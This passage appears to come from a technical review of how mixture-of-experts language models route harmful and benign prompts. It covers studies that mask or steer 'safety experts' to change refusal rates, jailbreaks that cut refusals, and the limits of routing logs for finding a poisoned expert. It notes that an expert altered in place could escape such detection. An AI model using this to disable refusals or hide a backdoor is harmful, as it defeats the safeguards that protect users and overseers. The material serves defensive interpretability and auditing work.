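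Both versions contain the same question, so the subject of the question cannot explain the scores. The wording of the answers still can, especially since Fayyaz and colleagues used only 12 different refusals. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to safe answers. Across the six models they studied, the experts with the largest differences were mostly in the middle layers.

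Siddiky studied Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct in May 2026 and found only a modest separation between harmful and benign prompts. The most frequently selected 174 of the 256 layer-expert pairs accounted for 80% of all selections on the harmful prompts, compared with 176 on the benign prompts. It would have taken 205 pairs to reach 80% if the router had used them all equally, so both sets of prompts used the experts a little unevenly.

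Siddiky then sorted the pairs by comparing each expert's average share of its layer's selections on the two groups of prompts. A pair counted as shared if the two averages differed by less than 0.05. This gave 216 shared pairs, 22 selected more often on benign prompts and 18 selected more often on harmful ones.

The high number of shared pairs is partly due to this threshold. Mixtral selects two experts per token, so a difference of 0.05 in share is a difference of 10 percentage points in selection rate. An expert whose selection rate rose from 25% on benign prompts to 34% on harmful ones would still count as shared, and so would expert B in the worked example. Siddiky chose the threshold by inspecting the scores. Each group had only ten prompts and there was no resampling, so it is also unclear how many of the other 40 pairs would keep their labels on new prompts.

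The gradient scores separated the groups even less, with 245 shared pairs, six that favoured benign prompts and five that favoured harmful ones. Gradients are much smaller numbers, so Siddiky used a threshold of 0.0001. The raw gradient ranking mostly reflected layer depth. On benign prompts, the highest score in the last layer was about 93 times the highest score in the first. Eight of the ten top-ranked pairs were the same for harmful and benign prompts, and all eight were in the last four layers. In the ranking by selections, only three of the top ten were the same. An investigator who uses gradients should therefore compare each pair's scores on the two sets instead of relying on the raw ranking.

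### Whether high-scoring experts affect refusals

A difference in routing does not show that the model depends on an expert, so all three studies then tested some of the experts they had identified.

For the detection group, *SAFEx* uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. Each probe predicted whether a prompt was harmful from one expert's average output over that prompt. Probes on the detection experts consistently did better than probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. So the detection experts' outputs carry more information about harmfulness, or about something correlated with it in the test prompts. The result does not show that this information affects whether the model refuses.

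*SAFEx* tests the response-control group more directly. It masks the group's experts by setting their router scores to minus infinity, so that the model can never select them, and measures the refusal rate again. The last column gives the refusal rate on jailbroken requests with no experts masked.

| Model | Routed pairs | Experts masked | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals on jailbreaks |
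|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Masking less than 1% of the routed experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points in every model. In Mixtral, masking two experts had nearly as large an effect as disguising the requests. This is good evidence that some of the chosen experts matter for refusals. But most refusals did not depend on them, since each model still refused 72% to 76% as many requests after masking as before.

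Fayyaz and colleagues tested a few of the experts most strongly linked to refusals by raising the router's scores for them, so that the model favoured them on every token. They raised the scores of 5 experts in four of the models, 15 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 20 in Mixtral, then judged the answers with a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3.

The proportion of safe answers rose most in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 7% to 27% on a set of jailbroken requests. In Mixtral it rose from 66% to 80% on one set of harmful instructions and by 3 to 5 percentage points on three other sets. Some models had little or no room to improve. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, already gave safe answers to every request in all four sets, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE got one percentage point worse on one set.

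The steering did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless questions that contain misleading verbs, such as how to "capture" precious moments, and every model answered all of them. This counts against the idea that the chosen experts only produce apologies, since favouring such experts on every token might make a model apologise in response to harmless requests too. The experts may still contribute mainly to the wording of a refusal after another part of the model has detected that the request is harmful.

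Siddiky suppressed five layer-expert pairs in Mixtral and compared its answers to 100 harmful prompts with and without the suppression. The number of restricted answers (refusals or answers that gave no meaningful help with the harmful request) fell from 24 to 14. Suppression turned 18 restricted answers into unrestricted ones, but it also turned 8 unrestricted answers into restricted ones. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

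Choosing five pairs by gradient score gave a clearer result. Restricted answers fell from 34 to 22. Fifteen answers stopped being restricted and 3 became restricted, an imbalance that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the unaltered model gave 24 restricted answers in the first experiment and 34 in this one, a gap as large as the effect of the first suppression. Siddiky warns against comparing the two experiments directly for this reason. There was also no test with five randomly chosen pairs, so some of the lost refusals could be a side effect of disrupting the model.

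In both experiments, the suppressed pairs favoured benign prompts. Their harm contrasts were negative, so ranking from highest to lowest would have put them at the bottom, yet suppressing them seems to have reduced refusals. A search for safety experts should therefore examine both ends of the ranking. Fayyaz and colleagues do this by ranking experts on the absolute difference.

### How concentrated is safety behaviour?

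*SAFEx* concludes that safety behaviour is "highly concentrated" in a few experts, while Siddiky concludes that it is subtle and distributed, with no small fixed set of experts controlling it. If *SAFEx* is right, a short list of top-ranked experts should include most of those that affect safety behaviour. If Siddiky is right, the list will miss many of them, so an expert's absence from it will be only weak evidence that the expert has no effect.

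The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measure different things. Most of Siddiky's evidence is about how widely the router spreads tokens, while *SAFEx* mainly examines what happens when the model loses certain experts. A router could use all 256 pairs almost equally even if refusals depended heavily on two of them. The studies largely agree on routing itself. *SAFEx* also finds that plain harmful requests and benign requests produce similar patterns, and that Mixtral uses its experts fairly evenly.

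The suppression results are also fairly similar. In *SAFEx*, masking two experts in Mixtral removed 28% of its refusals. Suppressing five experts removed 42% of restricted answers in Siddiky's first experiment and 35% in the second. Refusal could be called concentrated, because a few experts have a large effect, or distributed, because most refusals remain without them.

The choice of model explains some of the remaining difference. The main result in *SAFEx* comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and safety behaviour may well be more concentrated there than in Mixtral, which has eight. Consistent with this, Fayyaz and colleagues used 8% of all experts for steering in Mixtral and 0.2% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is weak evidence, because they chose the numbers to balance safety against general performance, not to find the smallest set that works. The choice of model also cannot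 explain any disagreement about Mixtral, since both studies tested the same Instruct version.

*SAFEx* also supports its conclusion by comparing mixtures with ordinary models. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by only 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, which has no separate experts. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B uses about 32 billion. Using less computation could make the mixture easier to jailbreak even if its safety behaviour were spread over all its experts.

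The scores probably matter more than the choice of model. *SAFEx* identifies its response-control group by comparing plain harmful requests with jailbroken ones, whereas Siddiky compares harmful prompts with benign ones. An expert that helps produce refusals but is also active in ordinary conversation could stand out in the first comparison and count as shared in the second. Siddiky's high threshold for a difference also makes experts more likely to count as shared.

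The datasets also differ. Mixtral refused 70.8% of harmful requests in *SAFEx*, while Siddiky counted only 24 and 34 restricted answers out of 100. Siddiky's category is broader than outright refusal, so it should have produced a higher figure with similar prompts and settings. Fayyaz and colleagues found that Mixtral responded safely to 66% to 82% of requests in three sets without jailbreaks, which is closer to the *SAFEx* result. Siddiky may have used prompts that Mixtral rarely refuses, or run the model in a way that weakened its refusals. Either would leave less refusal behaviour for the experiment to locate.

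Researchers could settle much of this by applying both selection methods to Mixtral with the same few hundred queries. They could then mask experts one by one, first in the order each method ranks them and then in random order. If refusals depend on a few experts, the refusal rate should drop sharply after a few of the ranked experts are masked, but stay high for much longer under random masking. If refusals are distributed across many experts, the rate should fall gradually in both cases.

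## Whether a routing difference reflects harm, topic or refusal

Suppose an investigator finds an expert with a large harm contrast. To treat that expert as suspect, the investigator needs an argument like this:

1. The router selects this expert more often on harmful queries than on benign ones.
2. The harmfulness of the queries causes the difference.
3. Harmfulness would not affect a clean expert in this way.
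4. The expert is therefore suspect.

A routing log gives direct evidence only for premise 1. Testing premises 2 and 3 requires controlled comparisons, and existing comparisons suggest that both often fail.

### Whether the router really favours the expert

Premise 1 depends on what the investigator counts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* compares routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that selects 4 of 32 experts for each token. The comparison counts only the router's top-ranked expert for each of the last five tokens of a prompt. Most experts showed little difference between the two sets of prompts, but a few showed large differences and looked like safety experts.

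However, the other three selected experts mattered almost as much as the top one, which on average had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. If the weights fall in equal steps, the top expert has a gate weight of about 0.26 and the fourth about 0.24. An expert could rank first on every harmful token and fourth on every harmless one. Counting only top-ranked selections, its rates would differ by 100 percentage points, although the router selected it every time and its influence barely changed.

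The router generally weighted the experts almost equally. The four selected experts held 15% of the total routing probability, compared with 12.5% if it had been spread evenly across all 32. Counting all four raised the entropy of the selection counts (a measure of how evenly the router spreads tokens) by 38%, and most of the apparent concentration disappeared. Part of that rise is automatic, because counting four experts per token spreads the counts. The near-equal weights are better evidence that routing was only weakly concentrated. An investigator should count every selected expert, or use mean gate weights, before claiming that the router favours one.

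### Other causes of the difference

Even a real routing difference may be due to something other than harm, most obviously the topic. The invented figures below show how often three experts in one layer process the tokens of three questions: how to make an explosive from cleaning products, how to make soap from cooking oil, and how to thank a colleague for a gift.

| Expert | Explosive | Soap | Thank-you note |
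|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 38% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| 7 | 15% | 9% | 8% |

When the benign query is the thank-you note, expert 3 ranks first with a contrast of 34 points, and expert 7 ranks second with 7. When it is the soap question, expert 3's contrast drops to 2 points, while expert 7's only drops to 6, so expert 3 probably handles chemistry. Expert 7 might respond to harm, or just to a word like "explosive".

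Differences in wording, like differences in topic, can produce a harm contrast. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which routing followed low-level features such as special characters and auxiliary verbs, with no coherent pattern by topic. This may be because those models had only 8 to 32 experts, too few for finer specialisation. Many harmful test prompts are commands ("Give step-by-step instructions for..."), so an expert that handles commands could have a harm contrast if the benign prompts are mostly questions.

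Using the same words in both sets does not completely solve this, because a word can use different experts in different senses. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the word "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "the central bank" at the first two routing steps measured, and 33% at the next. This is one word in one model, but harmful and harmless prompts often share words with several senses, such as "kill", which might well use different experts in a question about stopping a computer program than in a threat.

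Differences in prompt length can also produce a harm contrast, even though selection rates are already divided by the number of tokens. Lv and colleagues similarly divide each expert's load by the total for its layer. Suppose that every prompt opens with the same 20 formatting tokens, and that one expert processes all of these and nothing else. Its selection rate will be 50% on a 40-token prompt and 10% on a 200-token prompt. If the harmful prompts are the short ones, this expert has a harm contrast of 40 points. A token's position may matter in ordinary text too. *What Gets Activated* (2026) examines where in a sentence tokens activate certain influential experts, and gives the prominence of introductory context as one possible explanation for the pattern.

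Language can also affect routing, for instance if all the harmful prompts are in English and some of the benign ones are in Spanish. The effect seems to depend on the layer. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, point out that a router can respond to only part of the vector it receives. They split the vector x into two perpendicular parts:

$$x=x_{\text{vis}}+x_{\text{blind}},\qquad x_{\text{blind}}\cdot W_g=0$$

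The router's scores depend only on x_vis. Mixtral's router produces eight scores, so x_vis can vary in at most eight independent directions out of 4,096. The selected experts still process the whole vector, including x_blind.

Ye and colleagues then tested how well each part predicts a token's language, identity and position in six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. This information was mainly in the part the router cannot read, especially in the middle layers. It influenced routing mostly in the earliest and final layers. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the English and Chinese words for "overseas" took the same route. A harm contrast in a middle layer is therefore less likely to be a side effect of language or position than one in the first few layers.

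This affects how to interpret *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), in which Liang, Wang and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with plain versions of the same requests in OLMoE and selected the experts that were more active on the jailbreaks. Between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of the model's 16 layers. A jailbreak changes the wording of a request and usually its length, and this kind of information affects early layers. Liang and colleagues also found that the average routing difference was about as large in later layers. Early layers dominated the selection because their routing varied more from batch to batch.

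The model's refusals are the last major confounder, and they affect any log that includes generated text. Suppose an expert processes 60% of the tokens in apologies and 10% of all other tokens. If the model answers 80% of harmful queries with only an apology, the expert's average selection rate is 50% on answers to harmful queries and 10% on answers to benign ones. This difference of 40 percentage points may arise only because the expert helps to write apologies.

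### Controls that separate the explanations

Four comparisons can help to distinguish these causes:

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful prompt and a benign rewrite of it | Topic and sentence structure | Intent, and the words that express it |
| A harmful prompt with a supplied refusal, and the same prompt with a supplied compliant answer | The prompt | The answer |
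| A benign prompt with and without an added instruction to refuse | Topic and intent | Response style |
| Unrelated prompts of the same kind | Intent or response style | Topic, wording and length |

For the benign rewrites, the investigator calculates the difference within each pair and then averages over all M pairs:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{\ell,i}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[p_{\ell,i}(x_m^{\text{harmful}})-p_{\ell,i}(x_m^{\text{benign}})\right]$$

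An expert that handles chemistry should score close to zero, because it is about as active on both halves of each chemistry pair.

Fayyaz and colleagues supplied the model with prewritten answers, a method called teacher forcing. It lets the investigator log the routing for both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt, even if the model would always have refused. If the routing is similar in both cases, refusing does not need a separate route.

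A routing difference between a harmful prompt and its benign rewrite is hard to interpret without knowing how much routing differs between unrelated prompts.

### What the controlled comparisons found

*RASET*, in its appendix, and *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) both report measurements with all four comparisons. The same research group produced both papers, and the figures are identical wherever the papers overlap, so *RARE* is not an independent replication.

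Both papers use two measures. Expert overlap is the number of experts that two texts have in common among the eight with the most routing weight in each layer, averaged over layers. It runs from 0 to 8. Router-score divergence compares the full sets of routing weights, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

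KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of one set of weights to the other. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if the two texts use entirely different experts. The papers probably use base 2, because one published value is 0.7072 and the maximum with natural logarithms is 0.693. For example, if one text gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another text reverses them, the result is 0.12.

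The table below shows the results with supplied answers. "Same prompt" compares a refusal with a compliant answer to one harmful prompt, and "different prompts" compares refusals of two different harmful prompts.

| Model | Overlap, same prompt | Overlap, different prompts | Divergence, same prompt | Divergence, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
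| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

In all three models, changing the prompt affected routing more than changing the answer from refusal to compliance did. This is surprising because two refusals usually share much more of their wording than a refusal and a compliant answer do. The prompt apparently continues to influence routing well into the answer.

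The size of the effect is less certain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the divergence was 26 times as large for different prompts, but the overlap was lower by only half an expert. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports nearly even routing probabilities for GPT-OSS-20B, so the divergence over all 32 experts should be tiny. The values for that model are hard to reconcile with this, though they may have been calculated from only the selected experts' weights. The comparison within each row is therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

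The remaining comparisons use prompts only. The published tables omit the name of the model.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Coding prompts with and without an instruction to refuse | 0.0098 |
| Translation prompts with and without an instruction to refuse | 0.0346 |
| Coding and translation prompts, all with the instruction | 0.3379 |
| Coding and translation prompts, all without it | 0.4149 |
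| Coding prompts and harmful prompts | 0.5217 |
| Translation prompts and harmful prompts | 0.7072 |
| Harmful prompts and their benign rewrites | 0.1006 |
| Random pairs of harmful prompts | 0.2362 |
| Random pairs of benign rewrites | 0.2282 |

The instruction to refuse had little effect on routing, while switching from coding to translation had a large one. Coding requests with and without the instruction shared 7.04 experts, and translation requests with and without it shared 7.68, while coding and translation requests shared 2.93. Because Zhang and colleagues measured routing on the tokens of the request, not on the refusal that followed, the result gives little evidence about how the model routes the words of a refusal.

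The effect of intent was larger. Harmful prompts and their benign rewrites had a divergence of 0.10, about 43% of the value for random pairs. This figure probably overstates the effect of intent, because the rewrites are not very close. Of the seven pairs *RASET* lists, one turns a question about seducing a married woman into one about courting a girl, and another turns deceiving one's boss into getting a good job. Both change the subject as well as the intent. The divergence for random pairs, in turn, overstates the effect of topic, since those pairs also differ in length and sentence structure.

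*RASET* concludes that routing depends mainly on topic, and the evidence supports this for the models and prompts it covers. "Topic" is broad here, since coding and translation prompts also differ in vocabulary and format. The conclusion may apply less well to Mixtral, where routing hardly varies with subject matter and Siddiky found that benign and harmful prompts shared most experts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out experts linked to particular behaviours. An average over all layers and experts could be low even if a few experts responded strongly to harm.

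The measured divergence depends heavily on the choice of benign prompts. If one model produced all the figures in the table, using translation prompts as the benign set would give seven times as much divergence as using rewrites. Most of the experts ranked highest with translation prompts would probably be there because of the topic.

### Whether harmfulness can attract a clean expert

Suppose the controls rule out topic, wording and refusal text, and harmfulness does cause the routing difference. The expert is still suspect only if a clean model would not route harmful queries this way (premise 3). But clean models can have safety experts, and ordinary safety training may create the same pattern.

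Liang and colleagues trained every parameter of OLMoE to refuse jailbroken requests. They then ran the trained model on the requests with the routing recorded from the original model. If training had made the experts themselves safe, the model should have stayed safe. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers for three types of jailbreak. It includes a second model, in which Liang and colleagues fine-tuned only selected experts and separately trained the routers to route jailbroken requests like plain ones.

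| Jailbreak | Original model | All parameters trained | All trained, original routing | Selected experts repaired | Experts repaired, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

When the fully trained model had to use the original routing, its share of harmless answers fell by 38 to 46 percentage points, so much of its safety seems to have come from sending harmful requests to different experts. Its routers selected the experts most associated with successful jailbreaks 15% to 18% less often. Some of the drop in harmless answers could be general disruption from forcing the model onto routes it no longer uses. The repaired model is only a partial check on this, because its routing was already close to the original.

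Experts that gain harmful tokens in this way could have a positive harm contrast caused by harmfulness itself, and could be selected more often on harmful queries than in a reference model from before the training. Yet they would be clean and would make the model safer. Premise 3 is therefore unreliable for any model that has had safety training, and a contrast that survives the controls is evidence of poisoning only when other evidence supports it.

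### Experts altered in place

The method can also miss a poisoned expert. *RASET* and *RARE* both find that a model's behaviour can change while its routing stays nearly the same. The method is therefore unlikely to detect an expert altered in place, because the expert's harm contrast stays roughly the same as in the reference model.

The repaired OLMoE model is a benign example of this. The repair made all its answers harmless but changed its routing little. The routers selected the repaired experts only 5% to 7% less often on jailbroken requests, and the fully trained model's routing had moved five to nine times as far from the original. Part of this stability was deliberate, since the repair included training the routers. Even so, the same mechanism could make a model more harmful with similarly little change in routing.

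If the altered expert is in the model's last layer, no router processes its output for the same token. The prefill log for any prompt would then be identical to the clean model's, and the method would have nothing to detect.

Ye and colleagues found that the part of the vector that has no effect on one layer's router is the best predictor of which expert the next layer will select, with an accuracy of about 65% to 75%. So an alteration in an earlier layer could change later routing even if it does not affect the router in its own layer. The shift would appear in the selection rates of clean experts in later layers, and an investigator who ranked experts by the size of the shift would suspect the wrong ones.

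Broader changes to a model are easier to see in its routing. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,000 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. They compared each model's routing weights with the original's on the last token of harmful prompts. The gap grew during training and correlated strongly with the proportion of harmful answers, though some correlation is expected because both increase as training goes on. Better evidence is that penalising the gap during training reduced OLMoE's harmfulness score from 62 to 5.

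However, fine-tuning on 5,500 ordinary instructions also changed how the models routed harmful prompts and made the models somewhat more harmful. A large shift from the reference model's routing is therefore a reason to test whether the model is still safe, but it cannot show that anyone intended harm. A small shift is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because altering a few experts might change the routing just as little.

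### Small but consistent differences

Although topic affects routing more than intent does, even a small effect of intent can be informative if it is consistent. Suppose an expert's selection rate is on average only one percentage point higher on harmful prompts than on their benign rewrites, but it is higher in 45 of 50 pairs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the rate would be higher in at least 45 of the 50 pairs about twice in a billion tries. Even a search through all 1,024 experts across OLMoE's layers would be very unlikely to produce such a result by chance. A much larger average difference that came from only three of the 50 pairs would be far less convincing.

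Small differences can also add up across experts. Suppose that harmful and benign prompts differ on average by 0.3 standard deviations for each of 100 experts. If the variation between prompts follows a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies 56% of prompts correctly using one expert, hardly better than guessing. Combining all 100 experts would raise this to 93% if they varied independently. Real experts don't vary independently, so the gain would be smaller.

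Lv and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. They took harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, a set of test requests, and made benign versions by replacing the harmful expressions and keeping the sentence structure. A two-dimensional map of the routing data, drawn without using the labels, put the harmful and benign prompts in largely the same places. But linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the weighted combination of measurements that best separates two groups, distinguished them with an F1 score of 0.892. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts found with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and its maximum is 1.)

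A method that uses the labels can find a partly accidental separation because there are so many layer-expert pairs to combine, so performance on new prompts is a better test of whether classifiers can exploit these differences. The separation could also come from the replaced words. If every harmful prompt contains a word like "steal" and no benign version does, the routing of that one token might be enough to tell them apart. Testing the same combination on harmless sentences that contain those words, such as "How do I make my bicycle harder to steal?", would show whether the separation depends on intent or vocabulary.

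## Recognising a harmful request and identifying a poisoned expert

Suppose an investigator runs 1,000 requests through OLMoE and records how often the router selects each expert in a table, with a row for each request and a column for each of the 1,024 layer-expert pairs. The investigator would label rows to recognise harmful requests and columns to identify a poisoned expert. Success at recognising harmful requests is only weak evidence that anyone could identify a poisoned expert from the same table.

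A classifier for requests can add up small differences across all 1,024 columns, and it can learn from as many labelled requests as the investigator wants to collect. A classifier for experts usually has no labelled examples to learn from, because nobody knows of a poisoned expert in the model under investigation. Examples from other models would offer limited help, since expert numbers are arbitrary in a model trained as a mixture from the start. Two studies from 2026 show that routing can reveal harmful requests with high accuracy, but neither tried to identify a poisoned expert.

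### How RouteScan classifies requests

Lv and colleagues designed RouteScan (May 2026) so that a regulator could check for harmful requests without reading them. Its only input is the thread count for each expert during prefill, a proxy for the number of prompt tokens the router sent to that expert.

RouteScan first converts each expert's load to a share q of its layer's total. It then calculates two measures of how widely the layer spread the prompt's tokens over its E experts:

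$$c_\ell=\frac{a_\ell}{E_\ell},\qquad e_\ell=\frac{1}{E_\ell}\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_{\ell,i}\ln q_{\ell,i}\Big)$$

Here a is the number of experts that processed at least one token, so c is the fraction of experts in use. The exponential in the second formula is the effective number of experts, which is lower when a few experts process most of the tokens. For example, a layer with eight experts might divide a prompt's tokens among four of them, with shares of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Then c is 0.5, and the effective number is 3.2, so e is 0.40. RouteScan also records two measures of concentration, which are the difference between c and e (0.10 here) and that difference divided by c (0.20).

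For OLMoE this gives 1,024 shares and 64 layer statistics, or 1,088 numbers per request. RouteScan favours the numbers that separate harmful from benign prompts in the same direction in every training dataset, and drops those that score badly. A logistic regression then combines the rest:

$$s=b+\sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j$$

where φ_j is the rescaled value of the j-th number, θ_j is its learned weight and b is a constant. A final step converts s to a probability, and RouteScan flags requests with a probability of at least 0.5. The layer statistics describe how widely a layer spread the tokens without recording which experts received them, so that part of the evidence could not identify an expert even in principle.

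### How well it works

Lv and colleagues tested four models on two types of graphics card. They trained the classifier on several sets of harmful prompts and tested it on a different set. As in their HEx-PHI experiment, they made a benign version of every harmful prompt by replacing words, and they kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training or the test data.

Their main measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The table gives each model's range over the four test sets and both cards.

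| Model | AUROC | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.9760 to 0.9985 | 88.8% to 95.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.9504 to 0.9888 | 88.1% to 94.6% |
| OLMoE | 0.9189 to 0.9985 | 84.6% to 98.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9273 to 0.9981 | 85.4% to 95.5% |

RouteScan's AUROC was above 0.91 in every test, but an auditor also has to choose a threshold. The threshold came from the training datasets and did not always suit the new dataset. In the worst case, OLMoE on CatHarmfulQA, RouteScan misclassified about 15% of prompts and its F1 score was 0.847.

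The routing differences in the HEx-PHI experiment are probably real, because an accidental separation of harmful and benign prompts would not have carried over to new datasets. However, the prompts separated well only when the method used labels. They overlapped on a map drawn without labels, which groups prompts by whatever varies most, because the paired prompts had nearly the same wording. This makes a poisoned expert harder to find, since an investigator rarely has labels for experts.

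The doubt about vocabulary remains because the same word-replacement procedure produced all the benign partners. Tests of other detectors suggest that this doubt is serious. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examined classifiers trained on models' internal activations, using thresholds set on other data. Its main classifiers blocked most harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic, and a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to these requests.

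RouteScan also did well on types of jailbreak that were not in its training data. After training on plain harmful prompts and AutoDAN jailbreaks, it had an AUROC of at least 0.954 on jailbreaks made with two other methods. However, the benign prompts in this test were ordinary requests without jailbreak wording, so a classifier could have separated the groups by recognising elaborate or oddly formatted prompts. Testing it on harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats would show how much of its performance depends on detecting harm.

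### What the thread counts reveal about users

Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan's privacy on prompts made from synthetic medical notes. They trained a model to reconstruct each prompt from its thread counts. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals, and none of them recovered an exact name, date, age or other sensitive field. They also used a language model to check 54 reconstructions for paraphrased leaks, and it found none.

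The thread counts did leak some general information. A classifier that used only these counts ranked cancer-related prompts above others with an AUROC of 0.746, even in types of scenario it had not been trained on. Only about half of the prompts it ranked highest concerned cancer, compared with 31% of all prompts. Similar classifiers for severe and for recent illness did no better than guessing in new types of scenario.

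This protection depends on summing the counts over the whole prompt. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded which experts GPT-OSS-20B selected for each token. From these selections alone, their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages of web text. They estimate that one token's selections across all 24 layers can carry up to 206 bits of information, while about 18 bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary. A full routing log is therefore nearly as sensitive as the text. Very short prompts would get less protection from RouteScan, since the totals for a one-token prompt are that token's selections.

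RouteScan's design assumes that regulators can collect labelled data by sending their own test requests. A regulator could also use that data to calculate each expert's harm contrast from the thread counts, and so start searching for a poisoned expert without seeing any user's prompts. The search would cover only selection rates during prefill.

### A classifier that uses router scores

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) uses more detailed data and studies two mixture-of-experts models that accept both images and text, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B. A request to such a model can be harmful even when the image and the question are each harmless on their own.

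The classifier uses the router scores for the last token of the prompt, which can draw on all earlier tokens through attention. It includes the scores of every expert in every layer, even those the router did not select. For Qwen3-VL, a logistic regression assigns a weight to each of 6,144 scores. If the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.4, the system gives a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

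The test data comes from the HoliSafe benchmark and has one category of safe requests and four of unsafe ones. An error is a refusal of a safe request or a harmful response to an unsafe one, and the overall error is the average over all five categories.

| | Qwen3-VL alone | Qwen3-VL with classifier | Kimi-VL alone | Kimi-VL with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |
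| Safe requests refused | 3% | 5.5% | 3% | 12% |
| Harmless picture and question, unsafe together | 50.5% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Unsafe picture, harmless question | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93% | 13.5% |

The last two rows give the percentage of unsafe requests that the system failed to refuse. Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. For example, one of the failures on an unsafe picture came from a question about common features of modern kitchens, asked alongside an internet meme.

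The classifier also caught every unsafe request in two further benchmarks. But Yang and colleagues took only unsafe requests from them, so a classifier that flagged anything unfamiliar would have done equally well. Kimi-VL's accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary exam questions fell from 43% to 37% with the classifier, probably in part because the model refused some harmless questions.

Training a classifier on one kind of harm did not always help it recognise another. Leaving unsafe pictures with harmless questions out of the training data raised Qwen3-VL's failure rate on such requests from 14.5% to 83.4%, almost as high as with no classifier. The scores evidently contain several signals of harm, and a classifier learns only those present in its training examples.

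### Why a good classifier need not identify an expert

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against suspecting the experts with the largest weights in a successful classifier. They also tried steering the models by raising the router's scores for selected experts, following the approach of Fayyaz and colleagues. The scores they used to choose these experts had almost no correlation with the sizes of the classifier's weights, and the chosen experts held only a small fraction of the total weight. Steering had little effect, reducing Qwen3-VL's error from 33.6% to 32.1% at best.

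The mismatch arises partly because the two methods compare different things. The steering scores compare unsafe requests that the model refused with unsafe requests that it answered, while the classifier compares unsafe requests with safe ones. An expert could help to separate safe from unsafe requests without playing any part in refusal. The low correlation therefore shows that a classifier's weights are a poor guide to which experts affect the model's behaviour, though some experts may still be important for safety.

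Another experiment, without steering, supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on the scores of eight randomly chosen experts out of the 128 in each layer. It refused 10.7% of safe requests on average, compared with 5.5% for the full classifier, and missed only slightly more unsafe ones. With 64 random experts per layer, it was nearly as good as with all of them. Many experts carry overlapping information, so the classifier would probably perform just as well if an investigator deleted a poisoned expert's scores from the data.

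An expert can even have a large weight without responding to harm at all. Suppose expert 3 responds only to chemistry, while expert 7 responds to both chemistry and harm. Their router scores for four requests might be:

| Request | Expert 3 | Expert 7 | Expert 7 minus expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make soap | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Make an explosive | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Write a thank-you note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
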